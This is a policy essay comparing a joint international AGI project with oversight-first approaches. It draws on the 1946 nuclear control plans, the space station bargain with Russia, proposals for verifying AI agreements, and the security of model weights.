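*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed putting the dangerous activities under an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material, while countries kept research reactors and other safer work under licence. Inspectors would then no longer have to prove what anyone intended. Because only the authority could mine uranium, a national mine would be illegal whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The report calls the opening of such a mine a "red light", with no need to wait for evidence of misuse. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none gained too much if the scheme collapsed.

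Another reason the consultants gave for combining ownership with inspection was that an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the science and fail to recognise new dangers or new ways of evading the rules. They thought only an agency that did research and ran plants itself would know what to look for.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is the strongest historical precedent for consolidation, but its plan for ownership still relied on inspection. It called inspection a "vital" component of any system and proposed other measures to make the task small enough to be practical. The authority would have inspectors looking for illicit operations, mainly mining. Its first major job would be to find the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control, which the report's section on the transition called "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". An equivalent plan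 for AI would start by counting the chips.

The same chapter states American interests openly. The United States would keep its plants and bombs during the early stages so that it would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when the authority was founded, and that this decision would be made later.

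President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of the consultants' plan but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also insisted on definite punishments for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. One reason was how quickly a violator could build a bomb. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, he estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

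Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority full information on producing atomic energy once the controls and penalties were in effect. The charter would set the stages leading up to this, or the rules for moving between them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the first step was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States had given up anything comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

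Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to a cable home from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946), his draft convention would have forbidden countries to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and required them to destroy their stocks within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider policing and sanctions. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* records that measures to ensure compliance were to come only after the convention was in force. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations, not inspection, could guarantee peace.

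Neither side changed its position. On 30 December the UN commission approved a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko still objected that a ban on atomic weapons "should be the first step", according to the Australian delegation's account of the meeting. The American plan had effectively failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

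The failure of the talks does not show that either the Americans or the Soviets chose the wrong order. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make the talks fail, including mutual mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union also valued the talks as propaganda. A collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows Stalin and Molotov following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. One Soviet diplomat told an aide of Baruch's that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and a government with that aim would have rejected an inspectorate as well.

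The arguments made in 1946 are more useful than the outcome. Gromyko's plan resembles a campaign for red lines that leaves verification until later, an approach most of today's campaigners would consider too weak. The American plan resembles a joint project, but its designers put an inventory of raw materials ahead of nearly everything else. No government that year proposed relying on a joint project without verification.

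### From uranium to chips

The consultants argued that dangerous work depends on something scarce that an authority can control at its source, and that once the authority controls it, any activity by others is visibly illegal. The first claim applies to AI chips at least as well as it did to uranium. Belfield compares the number of companies that supply each.

| | Nuclear goods | Advanced AI chips |
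|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries | 1 to 3 companies at many steps of production |
| Stockpiling | Bomb material remains usable for decades | Chips fall behind newer generations within years or even months |
| Lawful uses | Power, medicine and research | Almost any business that uses AI |
| The dangerous product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model |

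The chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expected this concentration to last because it had taken decades and trillions of dollars to create, and because competitors had failed to break several near-monopolies despite the high profits on offer. The chips concerned are also only roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a control system could leave nearly everyone unaffected.

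These counts describe the supply chain in 2024. A few capable Chinese suppliers would matter more than the total number of companies suggests, because the controls are chiefly meant to restrain China, and one manufacturer that breaks the rules is harder to deal with than many that follow them.

The second part of the consultants' argument is harder to apply to AI. A uranium mine outside the authority would have been a warning sign because no country was allowed to have one. Under MAGIC or MacAskill's plan, companies outside the project could still own enormous data centres and use them to run AI services and train models below the threshold. Because only certain uses of a data centre would be illegal, inspectors would have to find out what people were doing inside, which is the task the consultants thought inspectors could not manage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Verifying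 International Agreements on AI* that determining how a data centre is used is much harder than locating it.

Governments could make violations easier to detect by letting only the joint project own large clusters of AI chips. Any other large cluster would then be a breach, and satellites might be enough to find it. The scheme for pooling compute in a few guarded sites comes close to this. But AI is already a major commercial technology in private hands, whereas in 1946 governments owned the atomic industry and nobody yet relied on it for much. Closing or seizing every large private data centre would be far more disruptive than taking over uranium mines, and most proposals for a merger do not suggest it.

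Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic than Belfield about how AI control compares with nuclear control. They note that countries can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and that the nuclear supply chain appears easier to control without much disruption to industry. The two views are compatible because AI chips have so few makers that production is easy to watch, but so many users that their use is hard to watch.

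The nuclear plan also included a technical mistake. The consultants relied on "denatured" material, which countries could safely use in power plants because it would supposedly be useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe say that this is not technically possible. MacAskill makes a similar assumption in restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities. If developers can't separate these from the useful ones, the permitted work could lead to the forbidden kind.

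The argument about expertise is stronger. AI changes quickly, and inspectors who have never trained a frontier model could easily miss an important new technique, which is a weakness in proposals for an agency that only inspects. An agency might make up for this by hiring experienced staff, testing companies' models and doing its own safety research, without competing to build the most capable system. That would be cheaper than a joint project, though perhaps less attractive to the best researchers.

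*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* offers a modern version of the consultants' reasoning. It argues that there may be no technical way to verify limits on advanced AI, and that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It therefore turns to an international monopoly. But the first claim also casts doubt on the monopoly, which needs a limit on everyone outside it. A monopoly helps with verification only to the extent that it makes forbidden activity easier to recognise, as a forbidden mine would have been.

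### How ready verification is

If a joint project needs verification, the practical question is how much of it governments could have soon. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods and sort them by the cooperation they require. A government can carry out five without the suspected country's consent:

- **Remote sensing:** satellites look for large buildings, cooling equipment and heat.
- **Whistleblowers:** governments protect and reward insiders who report violations.
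- **Energy monitoring:** unusual power use points to a large data centre, and gives a rough idea of its size.
- **Customs data:** officials look for unexplained imports of chips.
- **Financial intelligence:** banks report suspicious purchases.

States could start using these methods almost at once, because they have used similar ones for decades in other fields. A country determined to cheat could still evade each one, for example by putting a data centre underground and pumping the heat into a lake, building it inside a power station, buying through shell companies, or using older chips. Three other methods need the inspected country's permission because they involve visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Two more, in which chips report their location or forbidden uses, need new hardware rules and probably more research.

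Baker and colleagues set out four things a full verification system has to establish: that each declared model and its outputs came from the process its developer described, that the model passes the required tests, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest of the four. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching an undeclared run in a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. The cheat would use a hidden data centre, and the system would catch it only 30 per cent of the time.

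They propose six largely independent layers of checks, so that a failure in one need not ruin the others.

| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, suppliers that one side does not trust, and existing chips that may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared uses | Technical and security problems, and redesigned hardware for the strongest versions |
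| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, while a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the need to make sensors and build trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Uncertain results if few people know about the violation, or if they are loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Uncertain results if accomplices lie well |
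| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Uncertain and adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. The three that rely on hardware could probably be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found encouraging signs that every obstacle they identified could plausibly be addressed. But these solutions are still far from devices that the Chinese and American governments would both trust in their most sensitive data centres.

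Their system also covers only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so it would miss much smaller uses of a dangerous model. Governments would still have to decide which rules to adopt. Inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a limit, but the resulting model could still be dangerous.

The more recent *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* widens the problem. It lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on research, which might catch progress that uses too little compute to show up in a data centre. It doesn't settle what research the ban should cover, and inspectors could hardly begin until governments had decided that. Some of the difficulties resemble those raised by the consultants of 1946, who thought that tracking scientists would make inspectors unpopular everywhere.

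Nobody has given a convincing date for a complete verification system. Baker and colleagues say that progress depends on investment, pilot programmes and attempts to break the proposed methods, but they give no timeline. The 18-month estimate for prototypes of rule-enforcing chips covers only the first step. Engineers would still have to test the designs against skilled attackers, persuade chipmakers to adopt them, and wait for data centres to replace their old chips. If a large effort started now, hardware checks that rivals would trust might plausibly arrive in the early 2030s, though this is a rough guess. Devices that attach to existing chips could be ready sooner.

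In Gan's model, monitoring that is good enough at the start of a pause later becomes inadequate, because a secret effort catches up faster as compute grows. Safety research that both countries match and verify keeps the agreement workable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring keeps it workable until month 31.8. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but cheaper verification seems to help a pause last longer as well as making one easier to start.

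The long wait for hardware is the best argument for not making a joint project conditional on a finished verification system. If AGI is only a few years away, that condition might rule the project out. Governments could still track new chips, look for large data centres and protect whistleblowers while they negotiated. If those measures were in place when the project was founded, its members would have at least some idea of what rivals were doing. For the longer term, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts restrictions and verification first, in stages. A globally monitored development project comes near the end, as one of the conditions states might have to meet before lifting the restrictions.

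## How each order changes the reasons to join

Verification is of little use if the states that most need checking refuse to take part, and a joint project can't consolidate development if the strongest developers stay out. What would persuade them to join depends partly on whether the project or the oversight body comes first, because the two require members to give up different things.

| State | If the project comes first | If oversight comes first |
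|---|---|---|
| Leading state | Shares the cost and secures its supplies, but gives away part of the winnings | Keeps its companies and their profits, but has to let inspectors in |
| Ally with key suppliers | Gets a seat and early access, but stops its own frontier training | Gets checks on other countries' developers, but loses some customers |
| Rival | Gets a minority stake at best, in return for ending its own frontier programme | Gets limits on the leader, in return for limits and inspections at home |
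| State without an AI industry | Gets cheap access and a small share of profits, with little say | Gets some protection and a voice, at little cost |

### The leading state

The United States could try to build AGI alone, so a joint project has to offer it something better. MacAskill's note for Forethought lists several attractions. Partners would share the cost. Foreign researchers, and some of the best American ones, might be nervous about helping one country dominate the world but willing to work for several. Chip suppliers could supply the project first or agree to sell their best products only to it. Checks by other governments would also make it harder for any one person or group to seize control.

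Belfield adds a financial argument. Governments would probably borrow the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest data centres may cost. If several governments split the borrowing, lenders would be making several moderate bets instead of one enormous one, and might charge less overall. Private investors could contribute too. But Belfield's own model for the partnership, the Joint Strike Fighter, is notorious for cost overruns, so sharing the cost does not guarantee a lower total.

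Suppose the United States is in the lead and thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 by itself. Going alone is then worth 70 on average. Under MacAskill's plan, it would hold 52 per cent of the joint project, so its share would be worth only 52 even if the project were certain to succeed. The plan's other attractions would have to make up the difference of at least 18.

Savings could close the gap, but they would have to be large. A leader who paid 52 per cent of the costs instead of all of them would save 48 per cent. That would amount to 18 only if the project cost at least 37.5, more than a third of the value of the prize. Reduced danger could close the gap more easily. If racing alone raised the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, sharing would be worthwhile for a leader who counted the catastrophe as a loss of 180 or more. Anyone who takes human extinction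 seriously would put the loss far higher, but a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would give it no weight.

MacAskill distinguishes two scenarios that fit this arithmetic quite well. In one, American leaders expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, and sharing costs matters more. In the other, they think an intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The gains would then be so large that savings would hardly matter, but the United States would accept much greater costs and other countries might make more extreme threats. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second scenario, but that the first scenario is more likely to happen.

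MacAskill therefore suggests, among other things, making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion could be near. This could backfire, because a government convinced of the size of the potential gains but not of the danger would have a stronger reason to develop AI alone.

Belfield also expects the US government to worry about sharing decisions and secrets. Klaus Fuchs, arguably the most damaging spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield would address these worries by putting the data centres in the United States under American security and leaving final decisions to the US government. That makes the project easier for the United States to accept, but gives the allies less in return for their money.

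If oversight comes first, the leading country does not have to share the benefits of advanced AI, but its companies would have to accept inspections and perhaps limits on their largest training runs. The country gains only if the same rules restrain its rivals. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the states leading in AI include powerful ones that may be the most averse to global regulation.

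International agreements tend to face a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules can put states off and rules that every state can accept tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later withdrew. Large groups also tend to take longer to agree. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. This favours starting with a small group, which is possible whether joint development or international oversight comes first.

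The leader's companies have their own interests. Brundage suggests that they might accept a joint project as protection against being nationalised or regulated out of existence, and that chipmakers might see it as a source of sales. Belfield expects AI companies to insist on a share of the profits, and notes that buying them outright would cost trillions. Inspection threatens their ownership much less, but it could expose trade secrets. For that reason, the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

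### Allies with key suppliers

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can supply a joint project with chips, or chipmaking equipment, that the United States can't easily replace. They have a strong reason to want to join, since the alternative may be an American AGI they have no influence over. MacAskill thinks being shut out could, at worst, leave them completely powerless.

They could also threaten to make it harder for the United States to proceed alone. MacAskill suggests that suppliers could refuse to sell it chips or the machines that print circuits on them, or offer them to China instead. Other countries could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or build an "Airbus for AGI". MacAskill concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today. But governments that expected AGI soon might act very differently, and because the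 plan leaves the United States in control of most decisions, fairly weak threats might be enough to persuade it to join.

Belfield suggests that a project without the United States could combine Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. That could serve as a start, but it is well short of what Belfield expects frontier data centres to cost. A greater weakness is that the East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China, and Belfield doubts that they could protect themselves or that Britain and France would take over their defence. The allies would much rather join an American project than carry out the threat to build their own.

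Oversight first offers these countries less, because a supplier that helps enforce standards receives no share of AGI and loses sales to buyers who break them. It does offer some protection. A state that regulates its own developers doesn't want another state to become a "compute haven", which uses lax rules to attract companies as a tax haven uses low taxes. Withholding chips would discourage that. A supplier that thinks AGI is close would probably prefer to join the project, while one that mainly fears other countries' accidents has more reason to want oversight.

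### States without an AI industry

A country with no frontier developer gives up very little by supporting limits on frontier training. This may help explain why a call for oversight could attract Kenya and Kazakhstan in September 2026 but not the United States or China. For the same reason, a large number of signatures is weak evidence that a demanding agreement is achievable.

Some of these states would give up more under rules about chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that could resent losing access to chips for lack of an effective regulator. The Emirates signed the September call, which included no such rules. Poorer states might object that the agreement permanently divides countries that are allowed a powerful technology from those that are not, an objection some states make to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

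A joint project could, in principle, offer developing countries more. Brundage thinks they may reasonably fear missing the benefits of AI by default, and that a project needs a serious commitment to sharing to attract them. MacAskill would divide 5 per cent of the equity equally among countries in good standing. Each of the roughly 190 countries would get less than 0.03 per cent, plus a share based on its population. That might still be a great deal of money if AGI transformed the world economy, but a small country would have no obvious way to collect it if the project refused to pay.

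Belfield raises the possibility that poorer countries could bargain for a share of AI's benefits instead of receiving it as a gift. Under biodiversity agreements, they can get a share of the benefits in return for access to their genetic resources. They might be able to trade access to AI training data in a similar way, and rich countries also need help to prevent misuse that begins elsewhere. Belfield does not settle how much bargaining power this would give poorer countries.

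### Rivals and the chance of getting caught

A rival that could build AGI itself has much more to give up. In the invented example, suppose China has the other 30 per cent chance of winning. MacAskill would let non-founders buy up to 23 per cent of the project. Even if China bought all of that and received its portion of the equity set aside for every country, it would hold only about 24 per cent, before counting what it had paid. The leader would have exchanged a 70 per cent chance of winning for a 52 per cent share, and China a 30 per cent chance for a 24 per cent share, because the remaining shares would go to countries that could not have won alone. Both could still gain, but only if sharing made AGI more valuable or cheaper to build, or made a catastrophe less likely.

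Belfield's partnership would offer China no share. If China thought it couldn't win the race, it could accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating action such as cyberattacks or strikes. Belfield argues that China would fear a joint project less than an American one, because the number of partners would make it hard for any single leader to plan a surprise attack in secret. Brundage adds that a well-designed project could reduce the threat from an adversary's military AI and save the cost of matching it, but acknowledges that trust between the United States and China is very low or absent.

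If oversight comes first, a rival keeps its own developers and gets limits on the leader's developers. Its main worry is that the leader will cheat. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows how much detection might be needed.

Two rivals each get 80 if both hold back and 40 if both race. If one cheats in secret while the other holds back, the cheat gets 100. If the other side detects the cheating, the race resumes and the cheat gets 40. Let d be the chance of detection. On average, cheating is worth

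100(1 − d) + 40d = 100 − 60d.

Holding back is worth 80, so it pays when 80 ≥ 100 − 60d, which means that d must be at least 1/3.

If a joint project adds a benefit, b, for a country that holds back, the condition becomes 80 + b ≥ 100 − 60d, or d ≥ (20 − b)/60. A benefit of 10 halves the necessary chance of detection to 1/6, and a benefit of 20 reduces it to zero.

The benefits of a joint project and verification can partly replace each other. A country with enough to gain from cooperating needs less monitoring, which gives some support to those who favor a joint project. Supporters of verification can point out that better detection reduces the benefits the project has to provide.

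The reduction to zero depends on the generous assumption that a cheat loses the benefit even if nobody notices the cheating. That might be true if taking part used up the chips and researchers that a secret programme would need. Otherwise, the cheat would keep the benefit until someone noticed. Secret cheating would then be worth 100 + b, and holding back would make sense only when d ≥ 20/(60 + b).

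| Benefit from the project | Detection needed if every cheat loses the benefit | Detection needed if only a detected cheat loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 2/7 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/4 |

Under the more realistic assumption, even a benefit of 20 lowers the necessary chance of detection only from 33 to 25 per cent. This is a good reason to have some verification when the project starts, because the project can't withhold rewards from a cheat it hasn't found.

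The benefits of a joint project can also make countries more willing to accept verification. In Gan's model, the largest burden a country will accept from verification, in money or exposed secrets, depends on how much better cooperation is for it than a race. In this example the difference is 40, so a country would refuse inspections with a burden above 40. A project that added 10 to the value of cooperation would raise the limit to 50.

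The perceived danger of racing also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar model of two competing blocs and finds that an agreement is more stable when it prevents more risk of catastrophe. If both rivals valued a race at only 20, the chance of detection needed without a project would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. The paper also considers countries that defect suddenly. An inspector can report that a country has walked out, but may not be able to stop it from gaining a head start.

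The illustration leaves out the loss to the country that held back while its rival cheated. A one-in-three chance of detection might deter a calculating government, but its rival would probably want a higher chance of detection before trusting it. If either government expects the other to race anyway, it will race too.

### The space station: standards as the price of admission

In 1993 the United States used a joint project, its planned space station, to persuade Russia, a former enemy, to accept an existing standard, the Missile Technology Control Regime. The regime began in 1987 and was meant to stop exports that could help other countries build long-range missiles. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) explains that members applied its guidelines through their own export laws.

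Glavkosmos, a Russian space trading company, had agreed to sell India's space agency two cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold fuel, and the technology to make more. The Week dates the contract to January 1991, but *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) puts it in 1992. The United States considered the deal a breach of the missile regime's rules and imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. Russia, which had not joined the regime, replied that such specialised engines would be hard to turn into weapons.

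Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin discussed the dispute in Vancouver in April 1993. Yeltsin reportedly offered to cancel the contract in return for compensation. The Americans answered that a part in the space station and access to the commercial satellite launch market should be incentive enough. In June the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, postponed a visit to Washington after the Americans made clear that there could be no progress until the sale was resolved. The United States then threatened wider sanctions, which would have kept Russia out of the launch market, and set a deadline of 15 July.

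Russia gave way that day and agreed to follow the missile rules and withhold the technology from India, though it could still deliver engines. Scherr (1993), in *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines*, reported that Russia would start following the rules on 1 November and had frozen the sale until it could talk to India. On 16 July NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station.

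Vice President Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the formal commitment on missile exports on 2 September, along with agreements on satellite launches and human space flight. The United States promised Russia $400 million for its services in the early phases of the programme. According to the White House's *US-Russian Missile Export Controls Agreement* (1993), the July deal had "cleared the way" for cooperation in space. The station's existing partners, including Japan, Canada and nine European countries, formally invited Russia to join on 6 December. According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, Russia eventually agreed to sell India seven engines without the technology, although Indian scientists said they already had the drawings.

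American officials denied that they were compensating Russia for the lost sale. But Smith (2005), in *Space Stations*, points out that Russia had put the cost of changing the contract at $400 million, exactly what it then received for cooperating on the station. Smith says the missile rules were apparently a primary motive for bringing Russia in. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face*, Yuri Koptev, the head of the Russian Space Agency, told parliament that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India.

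The bargain seems to have improved the behaviour of the Russian companies that benefited from it. Logsdon and Millar gathered the views of ten specialists in December 2000, and nearly all thought the effect on the space industry was significant. The Russian Space Agency had set up an export control department and turned down a proposed contract with Taiwan. Companies that gained nothing from the station were more likely to look for dangerous customers. One sceptic thought the effect on proliferation was hardly significant, because the station involved only a small part of the rocket industry. The evidence is suggestive at best, because NASA paid for the assessment, one participant had worked on the original policy, and nobody had tried to measure the effect directly.

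The leader's expected savings shrank. American officials first estimated that Russian participation would save $4 billion, then lowered the figure to $2 billion. Government auditors found that it would also cost NASA $1.8 billion, which cancelled nearly all of the saving. The United States did gain politically. The House had approved the station's funding by a single vote in June 1993, but a year later, after Russia had joined, the majority was more than 100.

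Enforcing the standard became harder once Russia had joined the station project. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from paying Russia for work on the station, with a few exceptions, unless the president determined that Russia was acting to stop the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to Iran. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, astronauts could reach the station only in Russian spacecraft. In 2005 Congress exempted Soyuz flights from the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act*. At the time, the State Department was reporting that Russian organisations were still spreading missile technology (Smith and Squassoni, *The International Space Station and the Iran Nonproliferation Act (INA)*, 2005).

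The case supports a mixed sequence, in which a standard comes first and countries that accept it earn a place in the project. It gives less support to waiting for full verification, since Russia joined on the basis of a promise and its own export laws. A joint AI project couldn't copy this immediately, because governments have not yet agreed on an equivalent standard. China would also be harder to persuade than Russia was in 1993. Russia badly needed foreign money, and the threat of sanctions may have influenced it as much as the offer of a partnership. China has companies only months behind the frontier and would be giving up a chance to lead.

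India, which had no part in the negotiations between Washington and Moscow, lost the technology it had contracted to buy. The United States said space cooperation was possible with India too, if it followed the missile rules. Countries that depend on buying AI chips or models could be in a similar position if the United States and China made their own bargain.

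## Which order does more to stop dangerous AI from spreading

A country that can't buy advanced AI or join the project that builds it may still get it in other ways. It can steal a model's weights, recruit people who know how to train one, smuggle in chips, or download an openly released model. It can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Criminals could use some of these routes too, although few could pay for a large training run.

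Starting with oversight does more against most of these routes, mainly because common rules can cover developers outside any joint project. A joint project helps most against the theft of model weights, but only if its members guard the weights much better than companies guard theirs today.

### How well companies guard their weights

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights, and most discussion still uses them. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* explains. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the states best at hacking, and level 5 should stop most of those states' top-priority operations. Also in 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met level 3.

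Companies' security seems to have improved since then, but not enough to keep out a determined state. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who exploit previously unknown flaws. It added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

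Some of the intruders who got into AI companies' systems in 2026 were much less capable than a state. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and that nobody took any weights. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Using a model without permission is less serious than copying it, because the company can cut off the user. But these cases make it hard to believe that a well-funded intelligence service would fail.

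Companies know roughly what better security would involve. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a standard for the highest security level. Part of the obstacle is the disruption to everyone's work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, said that companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow development.

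Belfield writes that under the top two levels, staff could have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their own phones or ordinary tools such as Slack and Zoom. They might need permission to attend a conference abroad, and investigators would ask about their finances and whether they had family in hostile countries. A company that did this alone would probably lose staff to its competitors and fall behind them. Some of the measures might also be illegal, since an American employer generally can't discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Belfield therefore thinks companies are unlikely to move to these levels unless the government requires all of them to and helps them do it.

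The penalty for being the only careful company is an argument for common rules as much as for a merger. Either would remove that penalty, and rules could apply to existing companies. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a regulatory framework that counts the unauthorised copying of model weights as a "critical safety incident". An oversight body could require every developer to report such incidents, and could set a minimum level of security for anyone who wants to train a frontier model.

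A government-backed project would get more direct help from intelligence agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a 2024 RAND finding that a developer might be unable to stop theft by a motivated state without government help. Governments can vet staff and pass on secret warnings about attacks. Companies are trying to acquire some of this expertise, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But a government could also help several companies without merging them, so the need for its help doesn't settle which order is better.

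### Five targets or one

The simplest security argument for a joint project is that thieves would have fewer targets. If five separate projects each have a 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and a theft from one doesn't affect the chance of a theft from another, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. By this measure, a single joint project is safer only if its own chance of theft is below 41 per cent.

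This may be harder to achieve than it looks, because the calculation favours the pooled project by assuming that thefts are independent. AI companies use much of the same hardware and software, so a spy who finds a new flaw may be able to use it against several of them. If thefts always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 10 per cent, and the pooled project would have to have a risk below that.

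The count also assumes that every stolen model is equally dangerous. On average, the five projects lose half a model a year between them (5 × 0.1), whether or not the thefts are independent. Suppose each theft adds its own harm, and a thief would do k times as much harm with the pooled project's model as with a model from one of the five. Pooling then reduces the expected harm only if the project's yearly chance of theft is below 0.5/k. That limit is 25 per cent if its model is twice as harmful and 10 per cent if it is five times as harmful. In the second case, the pooled project has to be safer than each of the companies it replaced. MacAskill wants the project's training runs to be several times larger than anyone else's, so the theft of its model could well do more harm.

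Oversight changes the comparison by making the separate projects safer.

| Yearly chance of theft from each of five projects | Chance of at least one theft, if independent |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 2% | 10% |

A pooled project is safer only if its chance of theft is lower than the figure in the right-hand column. If common standards cut each project's chance from 10 to 2 per cent, the five together would be about as safe as a single project with a 10 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they would change with the arrangement. For example, intelligence services that now divide their hackers among five companies could send them all against one pooled project.

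Timing is the strongest reason to begin with standards. Governments might need years to found a joint project, and until it opened, companies would keep their model weights where they are now. Guarded buildings, vetting programmes and supplier checks all take a long time to arrange, and a later joint project would need them too.

### Keeping secrets among allies

One reader of the Intelsat report objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading through a project with many member countries, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Each member brings more officials and engineers, any one of whom could leak the technology if recruited by a spy. The objection applies to most designs for a joint project.

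Forethought accepts that more participants could make security harder, but argues that a monopoly could make the weights easier to protect. Under the draft treaty, a model counts as secure only if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, or realistically alter it into an unsafe one. This standard is close to RAND's level 5, which no developer has reached.

One reply from supporters of the Intelsat model is MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders, so that a spy in one country would get nothing usable. With nine founders and a two-thirds rule, a thief would have to win over or rob six of them. This protects stored copies well, but a model's weights must be in usable form while it runs, so a thief could attack a working data centre instead. Chips with secure enclaves, protected areas that shield data even from the computer's operator, would make that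 harder. Belfield wrote in 2024 that these were common on ordinary chips but less so on the most advanced AI chips.

Another reply is to put one experienced state in charge of security, as Belfield's partnership would do with the United States. This arrangement is familiar, since the United States already shares intelligence and develops weapons with its allies. Belfield still expects an allied project to be less secure than a purely national one, though more secure than private companies.

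MacAskill proposes spreading the data centres among the founding countries to stop Washington from seizing the project, but this would also give thieves more sites to choose from and more guards to deceive. Protecting the project from both seizure and theft would require several countries to reach a security standard that none of their companies has yet met.

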